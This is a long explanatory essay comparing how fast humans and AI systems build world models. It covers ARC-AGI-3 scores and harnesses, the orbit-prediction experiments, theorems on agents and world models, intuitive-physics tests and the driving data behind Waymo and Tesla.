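Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens until the player acts. The designers assumed only basic knowledge, for example that objects persist, fall and bounce, and that some pursue goals. They left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", which removes many of the cues that help people in Atari games. The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones.

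Anyone can play 25 of the games online. ARC Prize tests commercial models on another 55, the "semi-private" set, and reserves the last 55 for a yearly competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently.

The human testers were members of the public who came to a centre in San Francisco for 90 minutes. They received between $115 and $140, plus $5 for each game they solved. At least ten people tried each game, once each, and a game qualified if two or more of them finished it. When ARC Prize says that people can solve 100 per cent of the games, it means that every game met this standard, not that each person can solve them all. According to the figures in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, players finished the public games in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. All ten people who tried the game r11l solved it, but only two of the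 14 who tried bp35 did.

### Scoring by moves

The benchmark's measure is Relative Human Action Efficiency. For each level that an agent completes,

level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is the human baseline, the middle figure among the testers who completed that level. An agent that needs twice the human's actions scores (1/2)², or 25 per cent. At five times the human's actions the score would be 4 per cent, and there ARC Prize stops the run to save money.

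A level's weight is its number, so later levels count for more. Suppose an agent matches people on the first three levels of a five-level game, takes twice as many actions as they do on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or 47 per cent. A game's score cannot exceed 100 per cent, and the benchmark score is the average over all the games.

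The formula gives the maximum of 1.15 to any agent that uses at least 7 per cent fewer actions than the baseline, so a score of 100 per cent could mean that the agent was slightly better than people or far better. Most people would score below 100 per cent. OpenAI estimates from the public game records that the average tester scored 48 per cent, largely because so many didn't finish.

### From half a per cent to 100

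The winning entry in a 2025 preview competition scored 12.6 per cent on three hidden games without understanding much about them. It was a small network that learned which actions changed something on the screen, and it tried a great many actions. The full benchmark was much harder for the language models of early 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Opus 4.7.

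The table shows how scores on the semi-private games rose after that. The standard harness is the same for every company's model and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. In September ARC Prize added a second harness, the provider adapter, which also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises the history when it gets too long.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
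|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | not in use |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | not in use |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | not in use |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96 per cent of levels. In November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 Astra at 100 per cent and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1 per cent. GPT-6.2 Astra's run cost about $4,100, while its predecessor's had cost $18,800 two months earlier.

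The competition is a stricter test in one respect, because entrants can't use the internet and so can't call a commercial model. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the team Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track in December with 72.56 per cent. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. It fitted an open model with 176 billion parameters onto a single graphics card and had nine hours to play. The agent tested its guesses about the rules with short runs of actions and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts. It didn't change the model's parameters in response to the games. By the end of the year, an open model on one card was therefore doing far better than any commercial model had in the standard harness in July.

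### Letting the model remember

Part of the improvement came from giving models a better memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. The standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again from scratch each turn.

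The harness also dropped the oldest part of the history once the text passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so about 40 screens would reach that limit. On the public games, the human baseline averages 94 actions per level. A model that took as many actions as the human baseline would therefore lose the beginning of a typical level before reaching the end.

OpenAI's researchers kept the model's reasoning and had it summarise old history instead of discarding it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced a sixth as much text. These results are for one model on the easier games, but the changes are a convincing explanation for them, because a player that forgets why it made a move can't learn much from the result.

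Besides memory problems, models in the spring had trouble learning a game's rules. When ARC Prize examined 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, it found that the models sometimes noticed what an action did but drew the wrong general rule from it. In other attempts, they mistook the game for a familiar one, or finished a level without learning anything they could use in the next. Newer models also seem better at learning the rules. In the same standard harness, Opus 5 scored nearly four times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 translated puzzles into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections. Astra likewise wrote down game rules as logic and invented a shorthand for tracking the pieces.

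### World models written as programs

Several research teams went further and had the model write its theory of the game as a computer program. In the harness described in *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026), the model writes a Python program with four parts. The first turns the opening screen of a level into a set of facts, such as where the pieces are. The second calculates how an action changes those facts, the third draws the screen that should result, and the fourth decides whether the level is won, lost or still going.

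Tycho tests the program by running the agent's past actions through it and comparing the predicted screens with the real ones, cell by cell. A mismatch shows which rule needs fixing. Once the program reproduces the past screens, a search routine can try action sequences inside it until one wins. In the latest version, the agent can commit to a whole sequence at once, and the harness can stop the sequence at the first screen the program failed to predict.

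The program also has to keep track of things that aren't on the screen. In the game tu93, it starts with 50 moves, but a bar 64 cells long shows only roughly how many remain. After one move the bar shrinks to 63 cells, which fits any starting budget from 43 to 127 moves. After the second it shrinks to 61, which narrows the range to between 43 and 51.

Schema, another harness from July, works in much the same way. It checks each program against the full history, picks moves that will distinguish between rival theories, and cancels its planned moves when a prediction fails. It scored 99 per cent on the public games with two Claude models, although Lehmann and colleagues point out that it replayed any game scoring below 80 with the second model and kept the better result. With GPT-5.6 Sol it scored 95.35 per cent, according to Schema's announcement as quoted by westurner in a forum comment.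 Tycho scored 100 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol and one attempt per game, while the same model had scored 13.3 per cent on these games in the standard harness.

Writing programs accounted for less than half of the gain. Lehmann and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 once in each of four versions of Tycho. The model scores 4.8 per cent on the public games in the standard harness.

| Who maintained the program | Score | Levels completed, of 183 | Next screen predicted correctly |
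|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no program) | 79.1% | 157 | not applicable |
| The playing agent | 85.4% | 162 | 14% |
| A second agent, on request | 88.5% | 166 | 16% |
| A second agent, automatically after errors | 83.1% | 162 | 88% |

Even without a world model, Tycho raised the score from 4.8 to 79.1 per cent by giving the agent a complete record of its moves, a place to keep notes and Python to analyse both. Adding a world model, written as a program, raised the score by another nine points in the best version. Automatic repair produced by far the most accurate programs but a lower score than repair on request. Each version was run only once, so the difference in score could be luck.

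One of the failures shows why an accurate program may not help. In a game called sk48, the second agent built a simulator that reproduced every movement it had seen, but neither agent knew what the goal was. They assumed a picture at the edge of the screen showed the target and tried several interpretations of it. Each time, the program supplied a long plan for reaching the supposed goal, but nothing happened. After 314 actions they hadn't completed a level. Seven of the 14 people who tried the game finished it.

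The newest models need less of this help. When Lehmann and colleagues repeated the comparison in November with two GPT-6.2 models and two Claude models, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, every version averaged at least 98.7 per cent on the public games. Automatically repairing the program still reduced the number of moves, by about 5 per cent for the GPT models and by between 6 and 14 per cent for the Claude models, which almost never wrote a program in this format unless the harness required it. Automatic repair also cost about three to five times as much as leaving the program to the playing agent.

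### One level, move by move

A level of the game ka59 illustrates this kind of learning. The player has to get coloured pieces into matching sockets. Purple bands block ordinary movement, but dark red pistons extend every few moves and can carry a piece across. Three of the ten people who tried ka59 finished it.

By the sixth level, GPT-5.6 Sol, playing in Tycho, had a program that explained everything it had seen so far. All the pistons in earlier levels pushed downwards, so the program treated every piston that way. The new level had two pistons attached to the ceiling and one to the floor. A search of all 6,888 positions the program could reach found no way to win.

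The program had to contain an error. The positions of the pistons suggested that a piston might push away from whatever it is attached to, so the one on the floor would push upwards. With this rule, the search found a plan.

The plan's first move also tested the new rule. Orange markings appeared on the pistons where the rule predicted, along the top edge of the two on the ceiling and the bottom edge of the one on the floor. The agent noted that this confirmed which way the pistons faced, but that it had not yet seen one carry a piece upwards. On the twelfth move, the floor piston carried a green piece up through a purple band to the predicted cell. The rest of the plan worked without changes, and the agent finished the level in 45 moves, against a human baseline of 132.

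The program was a small causal world model because it predicted the result of an action that nobody had tried yet. The agent also made no moves purely to explore, since its tests were moves it had to make anyway.

### The dispute over harnesses

Astra's two scores in September started an argument about which one counted. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that OpenAI had announced the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) based on the score of 99.9 per cent, when Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the benchmark's own software.

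In March, ARC Prize argued against using special harnesses for official scores because such scores would partly measure the engineers' intelligence. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of a harness that researchers at Duke University built with three of the public games in mind. On a version of tr87, a game they hadn't seen, the harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent, but on bp35 the model scored 0 with or without it.

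OpenAI replied in July that a generic harness isn't neutral either. Its models are trained to build on their earlier reasoning and do so in its products, so a test that deletes that reasoning measures a setup no customer uses. ARC Prize now publishes both scores and labels them.

The provider adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people. According to ARC Prize, it preserves the model's own work and gives no advice about the games. Human testers could also remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier. The standard harness is more useful for comparing different companies' models, and it shows how well a model performs when it has to decide for itself what to write down. Fable 5.2's score of 81.2 per cent suggests that models are getting better at that too.

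Tycho's developers told it that the displays in these games might represent things like lives, timers and selected tools, and they improved it using some of the public games. Its results therefore show what a model can do with expert preparation, which the human testers didn't have.

### What a count of moves leaves out

In a post, ARC Prize called the Astra result a "step-function change" in what leading models can do, but said it wasn't claiming that Astra was AGI. It noted that the games are small, follow fixed rules and have definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Those features matter a great deal to the method, because they let a program describe a world of 4,096 cells exactly and a computer search all 6,888 positions of a level in a moment. Neither is possible in a kitchen, and how far the approach extends to larger worlds is still unknown.

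Within these limits, developers have closed the gap rather than worked around it. The model learns each game from about as much experience as a person needs, and often less. A ten-minute puzzle is a much smaller skill to learn than a new programming language, but it is still an exception to Patel's claim that pretrained models are slow to learn their next skill.

The score doesn't count what the model learned beforehand. Before its first game, Astra had been trained on far more text than any person could read, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar puzzles that training included. ARC Prize believes that developers had, deliberately or not, trained their models heavily on material resembling its two earlier benchmarks. Gemini 3 once used the correct colour code for those puzzles without being given it. The private ARC-AGI-3 games differ from the public ones to prevent this, but a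 company could still generate thousands of games in the same format and train on them.

Scores on the public games are harder to trust. In October, GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 25 in 6,147 actions. The human baseline is 17,135, and the shortest published solutions total 5,499. The model therefore used fewer than four extra actions per level to discover the rules. The games had been online for seven months by then, so either the model needs very few clues or it had seen some of them before.

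Thinking doesn't count either. On the final level of ka59, the agent made only three moves while it spent a long time correcting its program and working out a complete route. It then played the other 88 moves in quick succession. People also think between moves, so the omission helps both sides, but it helps AI more. Lehmann and colleagues estimate that a human brain uses about 0.1 kilowatt-hours to play the 25 public games. They estimate that Opus 5's run in July used 4 to 73 kilowatt-hours, and that a GPT-6.2 Sol run in November used 0.8 to 13. The ranges are wide because companies publish little about how much energy their models use.

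AI systems still cost more per game than human testers, but the difference is shrinking quickly. Astra's first run with the provider adapter cost about $340 per game. In November, GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model, scored 97.4 per cent for about $27 per game. The testers in San Francisco tried about nine games each, and ARC Prize paid them around $14 per game plus the $5 for a solution. More reasoning can also reduce the total cost. In the standard harness, Astra scored 38.6 per cent for $48,000 at medium effort and 62.7 per cent at maximum effort, which cost only $26,000 because it needed fewer moves.

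The human baseline doesn't measure the best people can do. Testers earned $5 for each solution and had only 90 minutes, so they had a reason to play quickly and little reason to save moves. With a bonus for every move avoided, they might study the screen for much longer before acting. On the other hand, the baseline includes only people who completed a level, so it leaves out those who found it hardest.

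### Other tests with new games

AI GameStore, from February 2026, uses games closer to those that people choose to play. It used language models, with human help, to make 100 simplified games based on the top charts of Apple's App Store and the PC game store Steam. It compared people with seven leading models that can process images, in short sessions. On most of the games, even the best models scored less than 10 per cent of the human average. The models had particular trouble with games that required memory, planning or working out how the game world behaved. They date from about the same time as the ones that scored under 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, so the result may be a poor guide to the models of November.

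In May, the best reasoning models matched people's number of steps in *Reason to Play*, but no model then available had scored more than about 1.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. The two tests used different games and different software, and it is not known how much each contributed to the contrast. However, OpenAI's experiment two months later makes it likely that the models available that spring could learn new games better than their ARC-AGI-3 scores suggested.

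## Orbits and physical scenes: whether prediction yields a causal model

The agents that did best at ARC-AGI-3 could test their theories of the game by trying actions. Most neural networks learn more passively, by predicting what comes next in recorded text or video. People who expect this to produce a causal world model often point to astronomy, where Johannes Kepler described the orbits of the planets accurately and Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravity. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a neural network would make the same step. The network predicted orbits almost perfectly but showed no sign of having learned Newton's law.

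### A network that predicts planets

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They turned positions into tokens by dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins. They then trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the next position. On solar systems it hadn't seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position. For predictions one step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that assumes the planet stays where it is.

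To look for Newton's law, they checked how well the network could learn a related task. The gravitational force between a star and a planet is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the network had organised what it learned around these quantities, a few examples should have been enough to teach it to predict forces. Vafa and colleagues gave it 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor.

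They also trained it on the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems. They then used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to find the law its predictions followed. Five samples of solar systems produced five different laws. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not include distance. For comparison, they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that bases each answer on the two most similar training examples. The search recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions all five times, so the task was feasible for a learner that started from the right quantities.

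Experiments with the board game Othello suggest what such networks learn instead. A network trained on lists of moves nearly always chose a legal next move. When Vafa and colleagues trained such networks to reproduce the board, the networks often got pieces wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the right one. The networks had kept roughly as much information about the board as their training task required. Pretraining still helped a transformer learn a different task, telling which colour had more pieces, which it did with 96 per cent accuracy, compared with 75 per cent without pretraining.

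### Was it a fair test?

The simulated planets didn't pull on one another, so every orbit was a perfect ellipse. Newton's method uses a force law to predict such an orbit from the planet's position and velocity, which in a flat plane come to four numbers. Kepler's method uses four numbers for the ellipse's size, shape and orientation and the planet's place on it. Both methods also need the star's mass or something equivalent. They are therefore about equally simple and accurate for undisturbed orbits, so training the network only to predict these orbits didn't reward it for finding a force law.

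A light planet's mass is also almost impossible to infer from its path, although the force depends on that mass. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the network two force readings from each test system. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose mass ratio can be inferred from their movements. That network's predictions followed F ∝ m₁ / eʳ, which is also wrong, although it correctly has the force weaken with distance.

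Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found a more mundane cause. The token for one bin starts out unrelated to the token for the bin next to it, and the network has to learn from data that the two are close together. If it learns this poorly, it will have trouble with a law that depends on distance. They found that the network Vafa and colleagues had published had learned it only roughly, and that a circular orbit appeared inside the network as four blurred clouds.

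Liu and colleagues trained new networks on plain coordinates, with some noise added during training so that small errors wouldn't build up later. They also varied how many past positions a network could see. With 100 positions, they could read the dimensions of the ellipse from the network's internal activity almost perfectly, and the force less well. With only two positions the result was reversed, and the force was almost perfectly readable. The reason is that over a short interval Δt,

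next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

so a network that sees only two positions has to work out the acceleration, which is proportional to the force.

This is a counterexample to the idea that a standard transformer can't learn forces from orbits, but it doesn't repeat the original test. Every planet orbited a star of the same mass, which makes the force much easier to calculate. Finding the force inside a network also doesn't show that the network would use it in a new task. The networks with long memories predicted orbits more accurately, so a developer who chose the best predictor would choose one that fits ellipses. Liu and colleagues got the force law by restricting the network's input, and they knew which restriction to try because they already knew Newton's physics.

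Neither team tested people, and most people would surely fail. Newton published his law of gravitation in 1687, 78 years after Kepler published his ellipses. The experiment is good evidence that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a causal model, but little evidence of how far AI is behind an ordinary person.

Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, without mentioning that these numbers were forces, and asked for the missing values. Most of the answers were poor, although Newton's law must have appeared many times in all three models' training data. The test covered only five solar systems, and much stronger models have since replaced all three.

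### Predicting what happens if something changes

Suppose a planet moves in a circle around a star. One program extends the ellipse that best fits the planet's past positions. Another calculates the star's pull and uses it to work out where the planet will go next. Their predictions agree as long as nothing interferes. The table shows what each program predicts if a mass suddenly changes but the planet's speed doesn't.

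| Sudden change | Program that extends the ellipse | Program that calculates the pull |
|---|---|---|
| None | Same circle | Same circle |
| Planet's mass doubles | Same circle | Same circle |
| Star's mass doubles | Same circle | An ellipse that dips to a third of the old distance |
| Star's mass halves | Same circle | The planet leaves and never returns |

The last row follows from two formulas. A planet in a circular orbit moves at √(GM/r), where M is the star's mass, and it escapes if it reaches √(2GM/r). Halving M lowers the escape speed to the speed the planet already has.

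An observer could not tell the two programs apart from their predictions of undisturbed orbits, even over a million years. After a disturbance, the program that extends ellipses would soon correct its errors by fitting a new curve, but it couldn't have predicted the change in path. The other program has a causal world model, at least of this small world. The difference matters most to an agent, because each of its actions is an intervention.

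### Why a capable agent needs a model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent that can reliably reach a wide enough variety of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch what it does can recover the model from its choices. The proof applies however the agent was built or trained.

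The method gives the agent either-or goals. For example, a robot might have a button that opens a door 70 per cent of the time. Its goal is for the door to open either at most 50 times in 100 presses or more than 50 times, and its first move commits it to one of those outcomes. A competent robot will choose "more than 50". If the number in the goal rises step by step, the robot will switch to "at most" at around 70, which reveals the probability that the button works. Repeating this for every action in every situation produces a complete model of what the robot's actions do.

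The recovered probability differs from the true one, P, by at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

where n is the largest number of steps in the agent's goals and δ is its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. If P is 50 per cent and δ is 10 per cent, an agent that handles goals of 101 steps must have a model accurate to within 7.5 percentage points. With 1,001 steps, that falls to 2.4 points. An agent that only pursues immediate results doesn't need a model at all, which Richens and colleagues prove separately.

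The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of situations, all fully visible to the agent and reachable from one another, and with rules that never change. Real environments often don't meet these conditions. The method seems to tolerate less capable agents, though. In an experiment with 20 situations and five actions, it recovered a fairly accurate model from agents that failed completely at some goals. But the theorem shows only that an agent's behaviour contains the information needed to recover a model. A huge table listing the right move for every goal would also count as having a world model, even though it does no planning.

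Both sides of the debate about AI can use this result. If AI agents can reliably complete long and varied software projects, they must have a good model of how software behaves, even if nobody can find it inside the network. The orbit experiment doesn't contradict this, because that network had no goals and took no actions. But the theorem also implies that training an agent to do almost anything in the real world is at least as hard as learning how that world works, and Richens and colleagues think it may be much harder. Where developers can't supply a good enough model in advance, the agent has to learn on the job, no faster than its surroundings respond.

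An earlier theorem, published by Richens and Everitt in 2024, deals with changed conditions instead of new goals. It shows that an agent that adapts to a large enough set of changes must have learned a causal model. Adapting to such changes takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals. To fetch milk from a fridge, an agent needs to know that pulling the handle leads to an open door and a bright light, but not whether the door controls the light or the light controls the door. If somebody removes the bulb, an agent that doesn't know which controls the other might conclude that the door is shut.

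### Surprise as a test of physics

Babies a few months old look longer at a box that should fall but doesn't. Researchers test video networks in a similar way, by showing them a possible scene and a matching impossible one. If a network makes larger prediction errors on the impossible scene, the researchers count this as surprise and mark the network correct.

Some early scores were misleading. V-JEPA, a video network from Meta, scored 98 per cent on IntPhys, a well-known test of this kind. *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues, 2026) then reported a flaw in the test. The test's designers had made impossible clips by joining pieces of two computer-generated videos, and the faint noise in the picture changed at the join. A simple detector for this change alone scored 99.8 per cent. After the researchers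 removed the flaw, the best network they tested scored 70.8 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

A network's surprise, meaning its prediction error, can also come from something other than the impossible event. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, trained a version of V-JEPA on video from cameras that babies and toddlers wore on their heads. The collection has 868 hours of video, about ten weeks of a child's waking life. An early version of the network judged only 66 of 150 pairs of videos correctly. In 19 of those 66, the errors in the part of the picture where the impossible event happened pointed to the wrong answer, but errors elsewhere in the video outweighed them.

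*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with more realistic scenes, such as a ball that rolls through a brick. Three people watched each video, and their majority verdict was right 96.4 per cent of the time. The best model of 2025 got 57.5 per cent. In November 2026, Villar-Corrales and colleagues quoted scores of 77.4 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 74.6 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon from a public dashboard. The video networks they tested themselves did no better than guessing. General-purpose models have closed about half of the gap with people on this test in a little over a year, while specialised video networks have barely improved.

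### Sounds, dominoes and tipping points

IntPhys-X, which Villar-Corrales and colleagues also introduced, requires the viewer to combine sight and sound, for example by matching two drumbeats to the right video. On tasks like this, people averaged 94.8 per cent and the best models about 65. In a harder task, the viewer learns which sounds go with which movements of three cups, then must work out from sound alone where a ball ends up. People got 84 per cent, and no model did better than guessing.

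Some models receive only a few frames of video per second, which may be part of the problem. When people saw only two frames per second, their score for judging whether sound and picture were in sync fell from 95 to 72 per cent. But they still scored at least 87 per cent on the other computer-generated tasks, so the frame rate can't explain most of the gap.

A model can match people's scores on a test of physical prediction without understanding the scenes as they do. In a test called Physion, a video stops early and the viewer predicts whether two objects will touch. *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the V-JEPA 2 network was right 73.2 per cent of the time and people 74.2 per cent. But the network's usual answer differed from most people's in 26.4 per cent of scenes, while two random halves of the human group disagreed in 4.8 per cent.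 People did better with dominoes and rolling objects, where one event leads to another, and the network did better with linked shapes. The network also needed about 8,000 labelled training scenes to learn the task.

*The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing interventions. It uses pairs of pictures in which a tiny change reverses the outcome. In one pair, for example, a box on a table edge is a few millimetres to either side of its tipping point. A model has to predict both outcomes correctly, so random guessing would score 25 per cent. The best of 11 video generators averaged 18.3 per cent, mainly because they tended to show the same outcome for both pictures.

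The pictures did contain enough information to predict the outcome. On the real-world pairs, where the best video generator scored 31.3 per cent, Gemini 4 Argon scored 87.3 per cent by answering in words, and 93.3 per cent when it could also write code to measure the picture. Most of these pictures were edited photographs or staged images, so Luo and colleagues chose the correct outcome when they made them rather than filming it. Telling the best video generator what should happen raised its overall score from 18.3 to 73.7 per cent, which suggests that it could often draw the right outcome but usually couldn't work out what it was.

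| Test | Best AI score reported | People | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys 2 | 77.4% (GPT-6 Astra) | 96.4% (majority of three) | 50% |
| IntPhys-X, matching sight and sound | 65.5% (JEP-AV, a Meta network) | 94.8% | 50% |
| IntPhys-X, three cups | 51.2% | 84.4% | 50% |
| Physion | 73.2% (V-JEPA 2) | 74.2% | 50% |
| Flip Test, real-world pairs | 93.3% (Gemini 4 Argon with code) | not tested | 25% |

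People are clearly better than AI models at following objects through time, especially when an object is hidden. The evidence that people are better at predicting what will happen next in a still scene is weaker. The success of code in the Flip Test fits the results from ARC-AGI-3, where models wrote their theories of a game as programs. A language model may do better by measuring and calculating than by imagining a video.

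### Can one world model be a thousand times richer than another?

Researchers can compare how much text people and AI systems need by counting words, and the amounts can differ by orders of magnitude. World models have no comparable unit of measurement, and test scores don't provide one. GPT-6 Astra makes about six times as many mistakes on IntPhys 2 as the panel of three people, but that doesn't mean its model of physics is six times simpler, and the ratio would change with an easier or harder set of videos.

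The number of parameters measures how much a network could store, which may be very different from what it has learned. The orbit network had 109 million parameters but had not learned the law of gravity, which fits on one line. On a test of whether objects move continuously, the smaller of two world models from Villar-Corrales and colleagues scored 73.2 per cent and the larger one 65.6 per cent. Counting the brain's synapses also measures how much it could store rather than what it has learned.

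Description length, the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions as a model, comes closer to measuring what the model contains. But a better model can easily have a shorter description. Newton's law replaces separate rules for planets, tides and falling apples, so by this measure it might count as less complex than a long list of memorised cases. There is also no general method for finding the shortest program, and nobody knows how to extract one from a brain.

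A third possibility is to measure the range of goals that a model supports, using the number of steps and the failure rate from the theorem by Richens and colleagues. This measure applies to both people and machines because it depends only on what they do. But it compares them only within one environment, so someone would have to decide how much performance in a kitchen should count relative to performance on a spreadsheet. The result would also be hard to express as a simple ratio, because in the theorem's formula, goals with 100 times as many steps require a model that is only about ten times as accurate.

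Ying and colleagues prefer to measure how quickly a learner builds a model of an unfamiliar game, rather than how much its existing model contains. They distinguish a model of one place, such as a mental map of New York, from general knowledge that also helps in the next city. A learner with better general knowledge should need fewer observations in each new place, and observations are easy to count. This gives a clear meaning to the claim that people build world models from orders of magnitude less experience than AI, though the claim is already false for the best AI models in the small worlds of ARC-AGI-3. The claim that people's world models are orders of magnitude more complex has no clear meaning without a unit of complexity.

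## Learning to drive

A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, by Patel's estimate. Some American states require more before they license a teenager, such as California, which requires 50 supervised hours. Self-driving systems have had millions of hours. They are an unusual case, though, because the best of them now crash much less often than human drivers on city streets.

### Counting the hours

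Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven more than 300 million miles without a human driver by late October 2026 (Fraga, 2026, *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*). Its cars were adding about 6 million miles a week in late November, according to FutureSearch.

Tesla has a much larger total, but its miles come from customers using FSD (Supervised), a system that steers, brakes and accelerates while a person watches and stays ready to take over. These customers had passed 10 billion miles by 4 May and were driving about 29 million miles a day, according to 新浪汽车's *特斯拉FSD行驶里程破百亿英里* (2026), a Chinese news report. By July the rate was 13.7 billion miles a year, according to a Tesla investor cited by Jin (2026) in *«Вояджер-1» почти за 50 лет пролетел расстояние, которое владельцы Tesla ежегодно проезжают*. At those rates, the total would have reached roughly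 17 billion miles by early December.

Waymo also trains and tests its software in simulation. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) mentions "tens of billions" of simulated miles but doesn't specify whether that is per week or in total. The table uses 20 billion as a minimum, with an average speed of 20 miles an hour for Waymo, which drives mostly in cities, and 30 for Tesla. The teenager's first 16 years are counted as 94,000 waking hours.

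| Machine experience | Miles | Hours | Relative to 20–50 hours of practice | Relative to practice plus 16 years of life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, driverless | 300 million | 15 million | 300,000 to 750,000 times | 160 times |
| Tesla, supervised | 17 billion | 570 million | 11 to 28 million times | 6,000 times |
| Waymo, simulated | 20 billion | 1 billion | 20 to 50 million times | 11,000 times |

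Patel puts the gap at a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 or more, even counting the teenager's first 16 years. Tesla's miles and Waymo's simulated miles fit that estimate, but Waymo's road miles are only about 160 times the teenager's total experience.

None of these totals measures how much data the systems needed. Waymo's cars drove all 300 million miles after the company had decided they could operate without a driver, so the figure reflects the size of the business more than the speed of learning. It also leaves out the years of testing with a person at the wheel. Most of Tesla's miles were probably uneventful, so the company has little reason to train on all of them.

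The teenager isn't the ideal standard either, because new drivers crash more often than experienced ones. Waymo equates 270 million miles with over 300 human lifetimes of driving, or about 900,000 miles each. An experienced driver halfway through such a lifetime has driven 450,000 miles, and Waymo's cars have driven about 670 times as far. That comparison covers only road miles and leaves out what the driver learned in childhood.

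### What a simulator adds

Drivers learn very little from most miles, and the most dangerous situations are so rare that even a large fleet seldom encounters them. If a certain kind of accident blocked the road in front of a car once in 50 million miles, Waymo's cars would have encountered it about six times so far, which is too few to learn much from. Only about one person in 55 would encounter it in a lifetime, but most people would have some idea what to do, because they know how heavy a truck is and what people do when they panic.

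The Waymo World Model, which Waymo (2026) introduced in February, can generate such events on demand. It is a network that produces realistic driving scenes and changes them in response to what the car does. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that had already learned from a very large and varied collection of videos. Engineers then trained it further to produce both camera images and readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Because of its earlier training on video, it can simulate things that no Waymo vehicle has recorded, such as a tornado, a flooded street or an elephant. The simulator therefore supplies some of the general knowledge that a teenager has before the first driving lesson.

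Engineers can control a scene by describing it in words or by changing the road layout, traffic lights, other road users or the car's own actions. They can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car would have sensed there. Long scenes, such as driving through a narrow lane, are harder to keep stable and need more computing power, so Waymo uses a more efficient version of the model for them.

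Being able to change what the car does in simulation matters most for learning. If engineers replay a recording, the other cars move as they did before, whatever the software does. In Waymo's simulator the other cars react, so if the software's car brakes, the car behind it brakes too. Engineers can take a real trip on which the car gave way and find out whether it could safely have gone first. To answer such questions correctly, the simulator has to be a causal world model, at least of traffic. Older methods rebuild a scene from recorded pictures and fail when the simulated car strays far from the original route.

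Learning through practice also requires a measure of success, and a drive across town has no score like the one at the end of a StarCraft game. Waymo uses another AI system, the Critic, to look for unsafe or illegal driving and uncomfortable braking, on the road and in simulation.

Waymo's announcement shows many convincing scenes but gives no measurement of how closely they match real traffic. If the scenes contain errors like those the video generators made in the Flip Test, the car could learn the wrong reaction.

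According to Knoche, Tesla also trains its software inside a world model learned from its customers' video. Knoche concludes that the lack of a world model can't be why self-driving systems need so much data.

### Is the car's computer too small?

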